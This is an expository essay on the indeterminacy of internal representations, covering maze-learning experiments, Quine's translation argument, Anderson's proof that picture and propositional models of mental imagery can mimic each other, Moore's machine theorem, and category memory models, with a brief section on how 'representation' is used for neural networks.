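# The indeterminacy of internal representations, in minds and in neural networks

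## What an internal representation is supposed to be

An internal representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour by standing for it. Most explanations in cognitive science rely on such states. Psychologists use a remembered layout of the town to explain how someone gets home when a street is closed, and a stored description of a face to explain how someone picks out a friend in a crowd. Researchers infer these states from what people and animals do. Critics argue that this inference is weaker than it looks, because a different internal state, used in a suitably different way, would have led to the same behaviour. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, where researchers can read every internal number but still have to find out what the numbers stand for, if anything.

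### A rat that finds its food

An experimenter always releases a rat from the north arm of a plus-shaped maze and puts food at the end of the west arm. After enough trials, the rat runs to the junction, turns right and eats. What has it learned?

Psychologists argued over this question through the 1940s and 1950s. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces the dispute in detail. Clark Hull held that the rat acquires a habit. The junction is a stimulus and the right turn is a response. Each time the turn leads to food and reduces hunger, the link between them gets stronger, until the stimulus triggers the turn automatically. Nothing in this account stands for the food's location. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns how things in its surroundings relate to one another, and he later called the result a cognitive map.

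Both accounts predict the same run when the rat starts from the north, so experimenters test them by releasing it from the south arm. A rat with only a turning habit turns right again and ends up in the east arm, while a rat that has learned the place turns left and goes west. Experimenters found both kinds of rat, depending on such things as the amount of training and what the rat could see around the maze. Goodman also reviews evidence that place learning relies mainly on the hippocampus and turn learning mainly on the dorsolateral striatum.

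A rat that goes west from both ends does not necessarily have a map. If there is a landmark near the food, the rat could simply have learned a habit of running towards it. In 1946 Tolman's team tried a test that was harder to explain by habit. They trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked the route and opened a fan of 18 new paths. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one leading almost straight to where the food had been. Textbooks still present this as classic evidence for a map in the head, but the result has not replicated well. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of the experiments. Tolman's team had also put a lamp behind the food, and in the later versions where human subjects took the shortcut, they were steering largely by a visual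 cue. The review covers a single maze, so it does not refute cognitive maps in general, but these problems undermine the experiment most often cited for them. Tolman's place as the founder of this style of explanation is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading his 1948 article in the light of later psychology badly distorts it.

Hull and Tolman disagreed about whether the rat has a representation of the maze at all, or only a chain of responses. If it does have one, there are two more questions, which are easy to confuse with the first.

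One is about *format*, or how the rat's state codes its content. The rat might have something like a picture, an array in which neighbouring elements stand for neighbouring places and one element is marked for food. Or it might have something like a list of sentences, such as "the food is in the west arm" and "the west arm is on the right as one comes from the north". Either format would let the rat find the food, but using the array would require a process that scans it for a direction, while using the list would require a process that draws inferences.

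The other is about *content*, meaning what the state is about and how it represents things as being. The rat's state might represent that there is food in the west arm, that there is food next to the landmark, or merely that eating follows on reaching this spot. A theorist could be certain that the rat has a picture-like array and still not know which of these the array represents.

### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

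Philosophers call the physical or computational state that does the representing the *vehicle*. In the rat, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing in the hippocampus, and the content might be that the food is in the west arm. Only the vehicle has physical properties such as weight or voltage. A representation's format is the way its vehicle is organised to carry its content.

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Egan illustrates the difference with an adding machine. A device adds if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that going into the state mapped to $n$ and then into the state mapped to $m$ always causes it to go into the state mapped to $n+m$. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. All the causation is among the vehicles, and it would be the same if nobody had ever thought of the mapping.

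Mappings are also easy to come by, as Egan remarks. If a device adds under one mapping, it still adds when every number in that mapping is doubled. The states that stood for 2 and 3 now stand for 4 and 6, and the state that follows them, which stood for 5, now stands for 10. Nothing about the device's inner workings favours the first reading over the second, so if one of them is correct, something other than the mapping has to make it so.

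Most philosophers want an account of representation to allow for error. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but the tree can't be mistaken about its age, as a person counting the rings can. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Egan quotes, argued that only a system that can get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right. The rat seems to be such a system, because if someone moves the food while the rat is out of the maze, it will run confidently to an empty arm.

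Which mistake a rat is making depends on the content of its internal state, though. In an early version of the plus-maze experiment, the only landmark was a reflective disc, and the experimenters tested the rats by moving it to the other side of the room. Rats that had been steering by the disc ran to the opposite arm. If such a rat's state had the content that food is in the west arm, the rat was right about the food but mistook another arm for the west one. If the content was that food is near the disc, the rat went to the correct place but was wrong about the food being there. The rat's movements fit both descriptions, and rival theories of content aim to explain what would make one of them correct.

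The linguist Noam Chomsky accepts that vision and language depend on rich internal structures, and he calls them representations, but he denies that they are representations *of* anything. On his view, describing a structure as "representing an edge" is a convenient way to classify it by its role in processing. Egan objects that this counts too many states as representations, because an intelligent system has all sorts of states between input and output, and surely not all of them are representations. The objection seems right about the word "representation", since a structure without content can't be wrong about anything. Whether science needs these structures to have content is still a fair question, and Chomsky thinks it doesn't.

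### Missing data and missing facts

As long as the rat starts only from the north arm, the habit account and the place account both fit all the observations. This is *underdetermination*, which means that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis, though one of them may be true. It is normal in science, and another experiment can often resolve it, in this case by starting the rat from the south.

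*Indeterminacy* can refer to two claims. The weaker claim is that no possible evidence of a given kind could settle which representation a system uses. For example, a rat's brain might use an array rather than a list, even if no behaviour the rat could produce would distinguish the two. The stronger claim is that there is no fact about which representation the system uses.

The best-known argument for the stronger claim concerns language. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine published it in 1960, and *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains it. A linguist is trying to translate a wholly unknown language, and her only evidence is what its speakers do and what is happening around them. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The speaker agrees when she points at other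 rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", but not when she asks in front of an owl, so the translation looks secure.

A second linguist translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" instead of "rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one, so every test that favoured "rabbit" favours his translation equally. The same is true of "brief time-slice of a rabbit". Pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one would settle the matter only if the linguist has correctly translated the words for "is the same as". If they mean "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker would say yes whether he was talking about rabbits or rabbit parts. A linguist can always keep an odd translation of one expression by adjusting the translation of others.

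Quine had a general recipe for such adjustments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Willard Van Orman Quine*, explains. Pair every object $x$ with a different object $f(x)$. For a physical thing, $f(x)$ might be all of space and time except that thing. Then reinterpret every predicate $P$ as a new predicate $P^*$, which is true of $f(x)$ exactly when $P$ is true of $x$. It follows that

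$$P(a) \text{ is true if and only if } P^*(f(a)) \text{ is true.}$$

The name now refers to something bizarre, but the predicate has shifted to match, so the sentence is true or false just as before. Quine regarded this as a trivial proof that the reference of words is indeterminate. He also held that whole sentences could have rival translations that differ in overall import, but there is no comparable proof of this, and in some late works he called it a "conjecture". The two theses are often given the same name, though the second needs much more defense.

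Chomsky thought Quine had merely rediscovered underdetermination. He argued that physical theories also go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is indeterminate in a further way. For anyone who accepts a complete theory of nature, that theory settles the physical facts. But two linguists who accept the same theory could still translate the same speaker in incompatible ways, and no fact would make one of them right.

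This reply rests on the premises that physical facts fix all the facts there are, and that the physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about how a speaker is disposed to behave. Anyone who studies internal representations has reason to doubt the second premise, since such work assumes that what goes on inside the head matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Quine took most attributions of belief to be true or false because of states of the believer's nerves, and saw no fact of the matter only when nothing in the person's nerves or potential behaviour would settle the question, as with some professions of faith in the nobility of man.

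Still, looking inside does not obviously help with the rabbit, because the recipe leaves the neurons as they were and changes only what their states are taken to be about. It works on the rat as well. Moving the disc can show whether the rat's state tracks the disc or the west arm, so this is ordinary underdetermination, which an experiment can resolve. But no rearrangement of the maze will show whether the state is about the west arm or about the entire universe minus the west arm. To rule out the second reading, a theorist needs a principled reason for treating one relation between the state and the world as the one that matters.

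The sceptics doubt different things. Hull doubts that the representation exists, and starting the rat from the south arm shows that experiments can help settle that question, at least by providing evidence against a simple turning habit. The argument that a different format with compensating processes would produce the same behaviour accepts that there is a representation but questions whether we can identify its format. Quine's argument, when applied to inner states instead of words, concerns content. Chomsky's doubt is also about content, but he rejects the question of what a state represents, whereas Quine finds too many answers to it. A person can consistently agree with Tolman that the rat has a representation, believe that watching it run will never show whether that representation is a map or a list, and be untroubled by the suggestion that it represents the universe minus the west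 arm.

### Neural networks, and a looser use of the word

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many simple, similar steps. Suppose one takes a camera image of the maze and outputs "left" or "right". The image enters as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and passes through a series of *layers*, each consisting of many units. In a basic network, each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. A layer with 500 units produces 500 activations for each image, and this list is a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space of 500 dimensions. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights typically begin as random numbers.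 In training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times, and nobody decides in advance what any hidden unit should respond to. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input.

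Engineers routinely call the vector of activations at a hidden layer a "representation". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe this sense of the word as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They quote a canonical 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, which presented deep learning as a way of learning "multiple levels of representation", each slightly more abstract than the one before. In a network that classifies images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. This usage is convenient, and it overlaps with the philosophers' usage because engineers also take the vector to encode something about the input or the task. But it includes no account of what determines the vector's content, or of what it would mean for the vector to be wrong. By this standard, every hidden layer has a representation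 of every input, even if the layer is untrained.

Landau and Keren accept the loose sense in engineering but object to arguments that begin with it and end with the strict one. Their main example is the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's group measured how similar a model's activations were for pairs of inputs, then compared these patterns of similarity across models. The patterns agreed more closely as models became larger and better, even between models of different kinds of data, and the group suggested that the models were converging on a shared picture of one underlying reality. This goes from a measurement of activation vectors to a claim about what those vectors are about, but two models could agree on every similarity without that settling what any state in either of them stands for. Follow-up work in 2026 by Gröger and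 colleagues raised a more practical worry, that larger models offer more room for accidental matches. When the researchers corrected for this, many of the reported agreements disappeared, though some more local ones survived.

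## Why different representations can produce the same behaviour

In the 1970s, psychologists tried to find out whether mental images are more like pictures or more like sentences, mostly by timing people's responses. People asked how many windows their home has often report picturing the rooms and counting. Nobody in the debate doubted such reports, but the psychologists disagreed about whether picture-like representations lie behind the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* points out that people use the phrase "mental imagery" both for the experience and for the picture-like representations that may lie behind it.

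Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn believed that people remember what they have seen in a spatial format, separate from the one they use for words. Zenon Pylyshyn and Gordon Bower believed that people use a single format for both, made up of *propositions*. A proposition is abstract, so an English sentence and its French translation can express the same one. It is true or false, and its parts combine by rules, as in LEFT-OF(lamp, chair). John R. Anderson had also favoured propositions, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) he concluded that behaviour alone could never show which format people use.

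Anderson defined a picture as an array of points that records the light from each part of a scene. Kosslyn and Paivio protested that no serious researcher believed in pictures in the head. Anderson replied that they had offered no other definite proposal. In the computer simulation that Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz published in 1977, an image was a set of points marking an object's outline in two dimensions, which is a picture by Anderson's definition and probably by most people's.

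### Timing mental images

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether the objects had the same shape. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the objects. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people were rotating one object in their minds until it lined up with the other.

Cooper and Shepard (1973), in *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, used single characters instead. Eight people saw the letters G, J and R and the digits 2, 5 and 7, each in its normal form or as a mirror image, at one of six orientations 60 degrees apart. They pressed one button for normal and another for mirror image. They took about 500 milliseconds for an upright character and about 1,000 for an upside-down one, and it made little difference whether a tilted character leaned left or right.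 So they seemed to mentally turn each character upright, by the shorter way round, before judging it. Response time rose gently near upright and more steeply towards 180 degrees, rather than in a straight line as it had for the 1971 shapes. Cooper and Shepard attributed this to the characters having a familiar upright position, which the shapes lacked.

On some trials, people saw an upright outline of the coming character for two seconds, then an arrow showing where its top would point, and then the character. When the arrow stayed up for only 100 milliseconds, response times rose with the angle about as steeply as they did with no warning. When it stayed up for a second, people took about 400 milliseconds to respond at every orientation. They reported that they had imagined the character, turned the image to match the arrow and then compared it with what appeared. Cooper and Shepard also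 ran trials in which the outline was already at the right angle, so people didn't need to turn an image of it. People were only about 20 milliseconds faster on these trials, so whatever they did while looking at the arrow prepared them almost as well as seeing the tilted outline.

In 1973, Kosslyn asked people to memorise drawings, such as one of a boat, and then to picture a drawing and concentrate on one end of it. They took longer to confirm a detail at the far end than one in the middle. In 1978, he and his colleagues had people memorise a map of an island, picture it, focus on one landmark and press a button when they had mentally travelled to another. The time they took increased roughly linearly with the distance between the landmarks on the map.

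In 1975, Kosslyn varied the size of people's mental images by having them picture an animal, such as a rabbit, next to either an elephant, which left little room for the rabbit, or a fly. People took longer to confirm that the animal had a certain feature when their image of it was small. They also took longer when they had to picture something complicated beside it. Kosslyn explained the effect of size by supposing that images have a grain, as a screen does, so small ones lose detail.

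In 1975 Paivio asked people which of two things is larger, such as a lamp or a zebra, without telling them to form an image. They answered faster the more the two differed in size. The same thing happened when they saw drawings of the objects in their true proportions, and Paivio concluded that people store sizes in an analogue form, much as a picture does. Anderson pointed out, though, that the effect was about twice as large with words as with drawings.

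Most of these arguments follow one pattern. People take about as long to process an imagined thing as a real one, or at least their times vary in the same way, so they probably use the same sort of representation for both. That may well be right, but it does not show that the representation is a picture, as Shepard acknowledged in a chapter with Peter Podgorny. Anyone who thinks that *seeing* a tilted letter produces a set of propositions can accept the whole argument and conclude that imagining one does too.

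### The same results without pictures

Anderson gave a propositional account of most of the experiments. For the rotated letters, he supposed that people store a description of the letter's strokes along with its angle from upright, and change the angle a little at a time. Larger angles take more steps, so response times rise.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had already objected to accounts of this kind. If a letter is represented as a list of relations, turning it through 180 degrees should be easier than turning it through 45, because one only has to swap left with right and top with bottom. But people take longer to turn it through 180. Anderson answered that gradual turning does not follow from having a picture either. A computer that stores an array of points can calculate their positions after a half-turn as easily as after a one-degree turn. Kosslyn and Shwartz's simulation turned images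 in small steps because they had programmed it that way, and a programmer could just as well make a program change an angle in small steps.

Anderson mentioned the scanning results only in passing, but his approach extends to them. Suppose people store each landmark's position as a pair of numbers and use another pair to track where they are attending. If they can change the second pair only gradually, they will take longer to shift their attention to more distant landmarks, even though nothing in memory is laid out in space.

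Anderson suggested that people told to picture something small call up fewer propositions about it. Kosslyn and Pomerantz thought this was ad hoc, since nothing about propositions would have led anyone to expect it. That is true, but a fixed grain is not an obvious property of mental pictures either, and one could equally have guessed that smaller images have a finer grain. The propositional account was arguably simpler, because Anderson's model of memory, ACT, already limited how many propositions could be active at once, and he had introduced the limit for reasons unrelated to Kosslyn's experiments.

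Anderson had little trouble explaining Paivio's comparisons. A proposition can contain a number, as in HEIGHT(zebra, 140 cm), and a process that compares two numbers might take longer when they are close. Nothing about propositions requires this delay. But according to Anderson, researchers expected images to produce it because people are known to show it when they compare things in front of them, and that finding doesn't show what format perception uses.

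The results Anderson found most awkward came from experiments on visual complexity. In 1976 Cooper and Podgorny asked people to recognise irregular polygons with between 6 and 24 corners, and the complicated ones took no longer than the simple ones. Other researchers had found that a face's complexity made no difference when people remembered it as a whole but did when they remembered it as a list of words. If all memory is in one format, it is strange that memory for what people have seen should follow different rules from memory for what they have put into words. Anderson noticed a possible flaw in the polygon test. Cooper and Podgorny had made the wrong answers by shifting corners of the right ones, and they shifted more corners on the complicated polygons, so someone who remembered only a small part of a complicated polygon could still have spotted the difference. He thought a fairer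 test would show people doing worse on complex shapes, but he had not run one.

Anderson was just as critical of his own side's arguments against pictures. Pylyshyn had observed that people forget meaningful parts of a scene, such as a lamp, whereas a damaged photograph might lose a corner. Anderson replied that someone might remember a chess position with pictures and words alone, by storing several small overlapping pictures of parts of the board, linked together and labelled with strings of words such as "knight attacks king". Losing one of these pictures would mean losing a meaningful part. Pylyshyn had also argued that people who describe pictures in words must translate through a third, more abstract format. By that reasoning, translating pictures into the third format would require a fourth, and so on without end.

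In all these arguments, someone pairs a format with a process that seems natural for it, then credits the format with the result. For example, a person can use either a map or a chart of distances between cities to find out whether three cities lie on a straight line. Kosslyn and Pomerantz thought the map was better for this, but a person using the chart can check whether two of the distances add up to the third. If the distances are 100, 150 and 250 miles, the cities are in a line. Which method is quicker depends on whether the person is better at judging lines by eye or at adding.

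Anderson concluded that an experiment can test a representation only together with the processes that use it. He then proved that the processes can always be adjusted to compensate for a change in the representation.

### Anderson's proof

Take any model of how a person gets from a stimulus to a response. It has three kinds of process. Encoding, $E$, turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal code. A transformation, $T$, turns one internal code into another. Decoding, $D$, turns a code into a response $R$. In the simplest case,

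$$R = D(T(E(S))).$$

For the rotated letters, $E$ forms an array from what the person sees, $T$ rotates the array by one small step, and $D$ compares the result with a stored array and produces a button press.

Now take a rival theory that uses different codes. Suppose there is a rule $f$ that pairs each of the original codes with one rival code, never giving two originals the same partner. Suppose also that a mechanical procedure, $f^{-1}$, gets back from the partner to the original. Then define the rival's processes as

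$$E^* = f\circ E,\qquad T^* = f\circ T\circ f^{-1},\qquad D^* = D\circ f^{-1},$$

where the ring means that the process on the right comes first. So $E^*$ encodes the stimulus in the old way and translates the result into the new code. $T^*$ translates back into the old code, transforms it and translates the result forward again. $D^*$ translates back and responds. When the rival model runs on the same stimulus,

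$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D\big(f^{-1}(f(T(f^{-1}(f(E(S))))))\big) = D(T(E(S))).$$

Each $f^{-1}$ undoes the $f$ next to it, leaving only the original model. This also holds with more transformations, because the translations between neighbouring steps cancel too. The two models therefore give the same response to every possible stimulus, and at every step the rival model's code is the partner of the original model's code.

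Anderson called the condition on $f$ the *preservation of internal distinctions*. Wherever the original model has two different codes, the rival must also have two different codes. The rival may have additional codes, as long as each of its codes maps back to the right original. Pictures made of cells meet the condition easily. Propositions such as "the cell in row 1, column 2 is black" can describe any such picture completely, and anyone with the full list can redraw it.

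The equation defines $T^*$ by way of the old code, but it fixes only what goes into $T^*$ and what comes out, so there may be a more direct way from one to the other. If people could rotate a description only by drawing the picture, turning it and describing it again, the description would hardly explain their behaviour. Anderson showed a more direct way for the letter R. He described it as five straight lines and a half-circle, with propositions for their lengths, the points where they meet and the direction of those points from a central one. Turning the letter changes only the directions, so $T^*$ can add a few degrees to each of them without drawing anything.

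The proof covers which response a person gives, but not when they give it. The imagery experiments were about timing, so Anderson needed one more assumption, that each step in the rival model takes as long as the matching step in the original. Suppose that the original model takes 30 milliseconds to turn an array, and that the rival goes by the indirect route and needs 5 milliseconds to translate in each direction. The rival must then do the turn in only 20 milliseconds. With a direct route, changing a number could be too quick, and the modeller would have to slow it down. Anderson admitted that knowing how the brain carries out these steps might rule out such changes of speed, but said that nobody had that knowledge.

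Anderson concluded that only decisive evidence about the brain could show whether mental images are pictures or propositions, and he didn't think any existed. Hayes-Roth soon published a critique, *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), and others followed. Theories of the mind are still testable despite Anderson's proof, because an experiment can show that a model makes wrong predictions, in which case every model that makes the same predictions is wrong too.

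### An L-shape in a grid

A case small enough to write out makes the proof easier to follow. In a grid of three rows and three columns, the middle column and the bottom-right cell are black, forming an L. The table shows the array for each quarter-turn clockwise, with 1 for black and 0 for white, next to an alternative code that stores only a shape and an angle.

| Clockwise turn from upright | Array, top row first | Shape and angle | Is the top-left cell black? |
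|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 010 / 010 / 011 | (L, 0) | no |
| 90° | 000 / 111 / 100 | (L, 90) | no |
| 180° | 110 / 010 / 010 | (L, 180) | yes |
| 270° | 001 / 111 / 000 | (L, 270) | no |

The rule $f$ pairs each array with the code beside it. A person sees the L at one of the four angles, imagines it rotated a quarter-turn further, and says whether the top-left cell would be black.

Suppose the L appears at 90°. In the array model, $E$ produces 000 / 111 / 100. $T$ moves the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ to row $c$ and column $4-r$, which gives 110 / 010 / 010. The top-left cell is now 1, so $D$ produces yes, and the person says yes. In the rival model, $E^*$ produces (L, 90). $T^*$ is defined as converting this to an array, rotating it and converting it back, which gives (L, 180). For all four codes, this is the same as adding 90 to the angle and returning to 0 after 270. The code has no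 top-left cell, so $D^*$ produces yes if the angle is 180 and no otherwise. Here the angle is 180, so the person again says yes.

Both models can also produce response times that rise with the angle. If each quarter-turn takes 100 milliseconds and everything else takes 300, a half-turn takes 500 milliseconds, whether the model moves cells twice or adds 90 to a number twice. Either model could also make the half-turn in one step, the rival by adding 180 and the array model by moving each cell to the opposite side of the centre. If people do take longer over a half-turn, that is evidence that they go through the positions in between, but it doesn't help us tell whether they are moving cells in an array or changing a number.

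If the code leaves out the angle, it is just "L" at every orientation. The correct answer is "no" for an L at 0° and "yes" for one at 90°, but both now have the same code, so a process that receives it must respond in the same way to both. (If it chose at random, it would still say "yes" equally often in the two cases.) No change to $T$ or $D$ can recover a difference that the encoding leaves out. So if people get these questions right, they are keeping track of orientation in some form.

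However, a single task may show very little about which distinctions people keep. To answer this one question, a person would only need to record whether the L was at 90°. That record would not be enough to answer a question about two quarter-turns, because the answer would be "yes" for an L that starts at 0° and "no" for one that starts at 180°. The more varied the questions, the more distinctions a person must have kept to answer them all.

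### What behaviour can fix

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter could learn about the inside of a simple kind of machine by running every possible test from the outside. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, such as whether a light is on. Together, the current state and the input, such as a button press, determine the next state. The experimenter can press buttons and watch the lights but can't open the machine.

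Two states of a machine are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Merging all equivalent states gives a smaller machine with the same behaviour. Moore proved that, for machines that can get from any state to any other, the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique except for the names of its states.

Suppose again that we have an L, this time hidden in a box with one button, which turns the L by a quarter-turn, and a light that comes on only when the L is upright. The light is off in three of the four states, but these states are not equivalent, because turning it on takes three presses from 90°, two from 180° and one from 270°. The smallest machine that behaves this way therefore has four states in a ring, with the light on in one of them.

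Another box might have eight states and count presses from 0 to 7 before starting again, with the light on at 0 and 4. The light comes on after the same numbers of presses from 1 as from 5, so these two states are equivalent, as are 0 and 4, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. Merging each pair gives the ring of four. Nobody outside could tell which box they had, because the extra states never affect the light. Nor could they tell whether the smaller box's four states were arrays or angles.

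Anderson's proof constructs rivals that behave alike, and Moore's theorem shows what they have in common. For machines of this kind, behaviour determines the smallest set of states a system needs to distinguish, and how each input moves it from one to another. Knowing this would rule out many theories, but it leaves open what each state is made of and whether the system also keeps distinctions it never uses.

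All this assumes that the experimenter has made every possible test, which nobody can do. Moore also proved that, for any finite series of tests, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently on a later test. For example, a box could light up on every fourth press for a thousand presses and then go dark for a while. This is only underdetermination, because more presses would reveal the difference, and knowing a limit on the number of states would help to rule it out. No further presses would distinguish the array from the angle. The theorem is also about an idealised machine that works in discrete steps and never makes random errors, and Moore ignored how long each step takes. People fit this description less neatly, and psychologists can measure how long they take to respond.

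### Stored examples and stored summaries

Psychologists who study categories have a similar dispute over what people store when they learn what a dog is. One theory is that people store the individual dogs they have met and compare new animals with all of them, and another is that they store a summary, or *prototype*, of what dogs are typically like. People often classify highly typical examples well even when they have never seen them before, which looks like evidence for a stored summary.

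Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, showed that a memory system can retrieve a category's prototype without having stored it. His simulation, MINERVA 2, stores a separate record of every experience and no summaries. A cue activates all the records at once, the similar ones most strongly, and the program retrieves their combined content. When the cue is the name of a category, this combined content can be a prototype, which the program computes only at retrieval.

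In *On the Indistinguishability of Exemplar Memory and Abstraction in Category Representation* (1990), Lawrence Barsalou argued that theories based on stored examples and theories based on summaries can each mimic the other. A theorist who favours stored examples can always propose that people work out a summary from them later, and one who favours summaries can propose that they include which features go together as well as how common each feature is. Experiments can still refute particular models of either kind, but Barsalou thought that behaviour could not decide between examples and summaries in general.

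How rich a summary has to be depends on how people would have used the examples. Suppose that someone records three features of each dog, in this order: whether it has a tail, barks and fetches. The record has a 1 for yes and a −1 for no. Here are two possible memories of three dogs:

- Memory A: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1)
- Memory B: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1)

Both add up, feature by feature, to (3, 1, 1), so a summary that keeps only totals or averages is the same for each.

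A new dog has a tail, barks and fetches. We measure its similarity to each stored dog by multiplying the two records feature by feature and adding the results. The similarities are 3, 1 and 1 in memory A, and 3, 3 and −1 in memory B. If the new dog's familiarity is the sum of these similarities, it is 5 in both memories. The totals alone also give 5, and they give the same familiarity as the stored examples for every possible new dog.

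MINERVA 2 cubes each similarity before adding, so close matches count for much more. Ignoring a constant scale factor, the new dog's familiarity is then $27+1+1=29$ for memory A and $27+27-1=53$ for memory B. Totals alone can no longer mimic the examples, just as the code "L" could not mimic the array, because the totals don't record that barking and fetching went together in memory B but usually not in memory A.

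One extra number is enough to repair the summary. Multiply the three features of each stored dog together and add up the results, which gives $P=-1$ for memory A and $P=3$ for memory B. If the totals are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ and the new dog's features are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, then its familiarity is always

$$7(x_1s_1+x_2s_2+x_3s_3)+6x_1x_2x_3P.$$

For the new dog this gives $35-6=29$ and $35+18=53$, as before. Four numbers now replace a separate record of every dog, however many dogs there were. An experiment showing that people notice which features go together counts against a summary that keeps only averages, but someone who believes in summaries can reply by adding $P$ to the summary.

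## Replies to the argument from mimicry

Anderson's critics attacked the conclusions he drew from his proof more than the proof itself. Hayes-Roth wrote that the theorem does not support those conclusions and listed five fallacies in the argument. Pylyshyn published a separate critique in 1979, and Anderson answered both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

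### Theories people hold and theories made to order

Hayes-Roth argued that behaviour can distinguish rival models. In a related objection, he argued that the states of one theory do not always match those of another one-to-one. Anderson could construct a rival whose states do match, but psychologists usually want to compare two theories that people already hold, and the codes in those theories may not match one-to-one.

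Suppose someone pictures a tiny mouse, first with whiskers and then without. An array whose cells are much wider than a whisker represents both mice identically, while a list of propositions distinguishes them by one entry, HAS(mouse, whiskers). No one-to-one rule connects these codes, and an experiment can distinguish the theories, because only the array theory predicts that people will confuse the two mice. If people do confuse them, a propositional theorist can use Anderson's reply that people call up fewer propositions for small images. Both theories then keep the same distinctions, and the proof applies again. Hayes-Roth is therefore right that differences in representation can affect performance and that behaviour can refute one of two existing theories, but as Anderson argues, someone can always revise the refuted theory without changing its format.

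Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit just because it can account for the data behind an image theory. This is fair, because a result supports a theory that predicted it more than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. But the point doesn't help image theories much, since Kosslyn and Shwartz's program rotated images gradually only because they had written it that way.

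Hayes-Roth also called it a fallacy to believe that image theories are useless for research until someone defines an image precisely. The history of the subject supports him here. Shepard and Metzler had no working model of an image when they discovered how response time depends on angle. But a vague theory is much less useful for settling the format, because nobody can tell which arrays or lists would count against it. Hayes-Roth's remaining charge concerned parsimony, which Anderson had allowed as a further criterion.

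### Same answers, different steps

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, complained that Anderson had overlooked the difference between what a process produces and the evidence about how it produces it. Two theories can predict all the same answers from a person but describe different steps for reaching them.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when given those numbers, but returns 126 when given 6. It could be calculating

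$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n,$$

or it could be using the same formula with $2n-n$ in place of the final $n$. Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about the machine, since a computer that uses the longer formula has to double 6 and then take 6 away, and one that uses the shorter formula doesn't.

Philosophers call two procedures *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. For *strong equivalence*, Buller also requires that each intermediate state of one procedure has exactly one counterpart in the other, and that whenever the first procedure goes from one state to another, the second goes between their counterparts in the same order. Flanagan's two formulas fail this test because one has an extra step.

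By this definition, Anderson's picture theory and its propositional double are strongly equivalent. His rule $f$ pairs each code in one theory with a code in the other. Because $T^*=f\circ T\circ f^{-1}$, whenever $T$ turns one code into another, $T^*$ turns the first code's partner into the second's. Even a complete record of how many steps people take, and in what order, would therefore not distinguish the two theories.

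Pylyshyn had a stricter standard in mind. A psychologist who holds that people store LEFT-OF(lamp, chair) may well be claiming that something in the head corresponds to each part of the expression, whereas physicists who write classical mechanics in Newton's form or Hamilton's make no claim about the notation. Pylyshyn also suggested what could count as evidence for separate stored items. Suppose a set of 30 rules and a set of 40 produce the same behaviour. If people can gain or lose the 40 one at a time, as they can with traffic rules, that favours the theory with 40. But this evidence is about where the divisions in memory fall, and theories in different formats can put them in the same places. For instance, people could lose Anderson's overlapping pictures of a chessboard one by one, just as they could lose propositions.

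Pylyshyn objected to claims of indeterminacy in general. He argued that a claim can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it, and that the mere possibility of a rival nobody has yet formulated is no more troubling in psychology than in physics. This is a good answer to someone who thinks there is no fact about the format of mental images, but Anderson's claim was only about what behaviour could show. His claim also goes beyond ordinary underdetermination, because his recipe supplies a rival that matches every possible response, including those nobody has collected yet.

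### Using time to count steps

Psychologists can't watch the steps, but they can rank problems by how hard a theory predicts they will be and compare this with how hard people find them. If a theory of mental arithmetic needs more steps for 47 + 38 than for 42 + 31 because the first sum involves carrying, people should find 47 + 38 harder. Pylyshyn called this *relative complexity evidence*.

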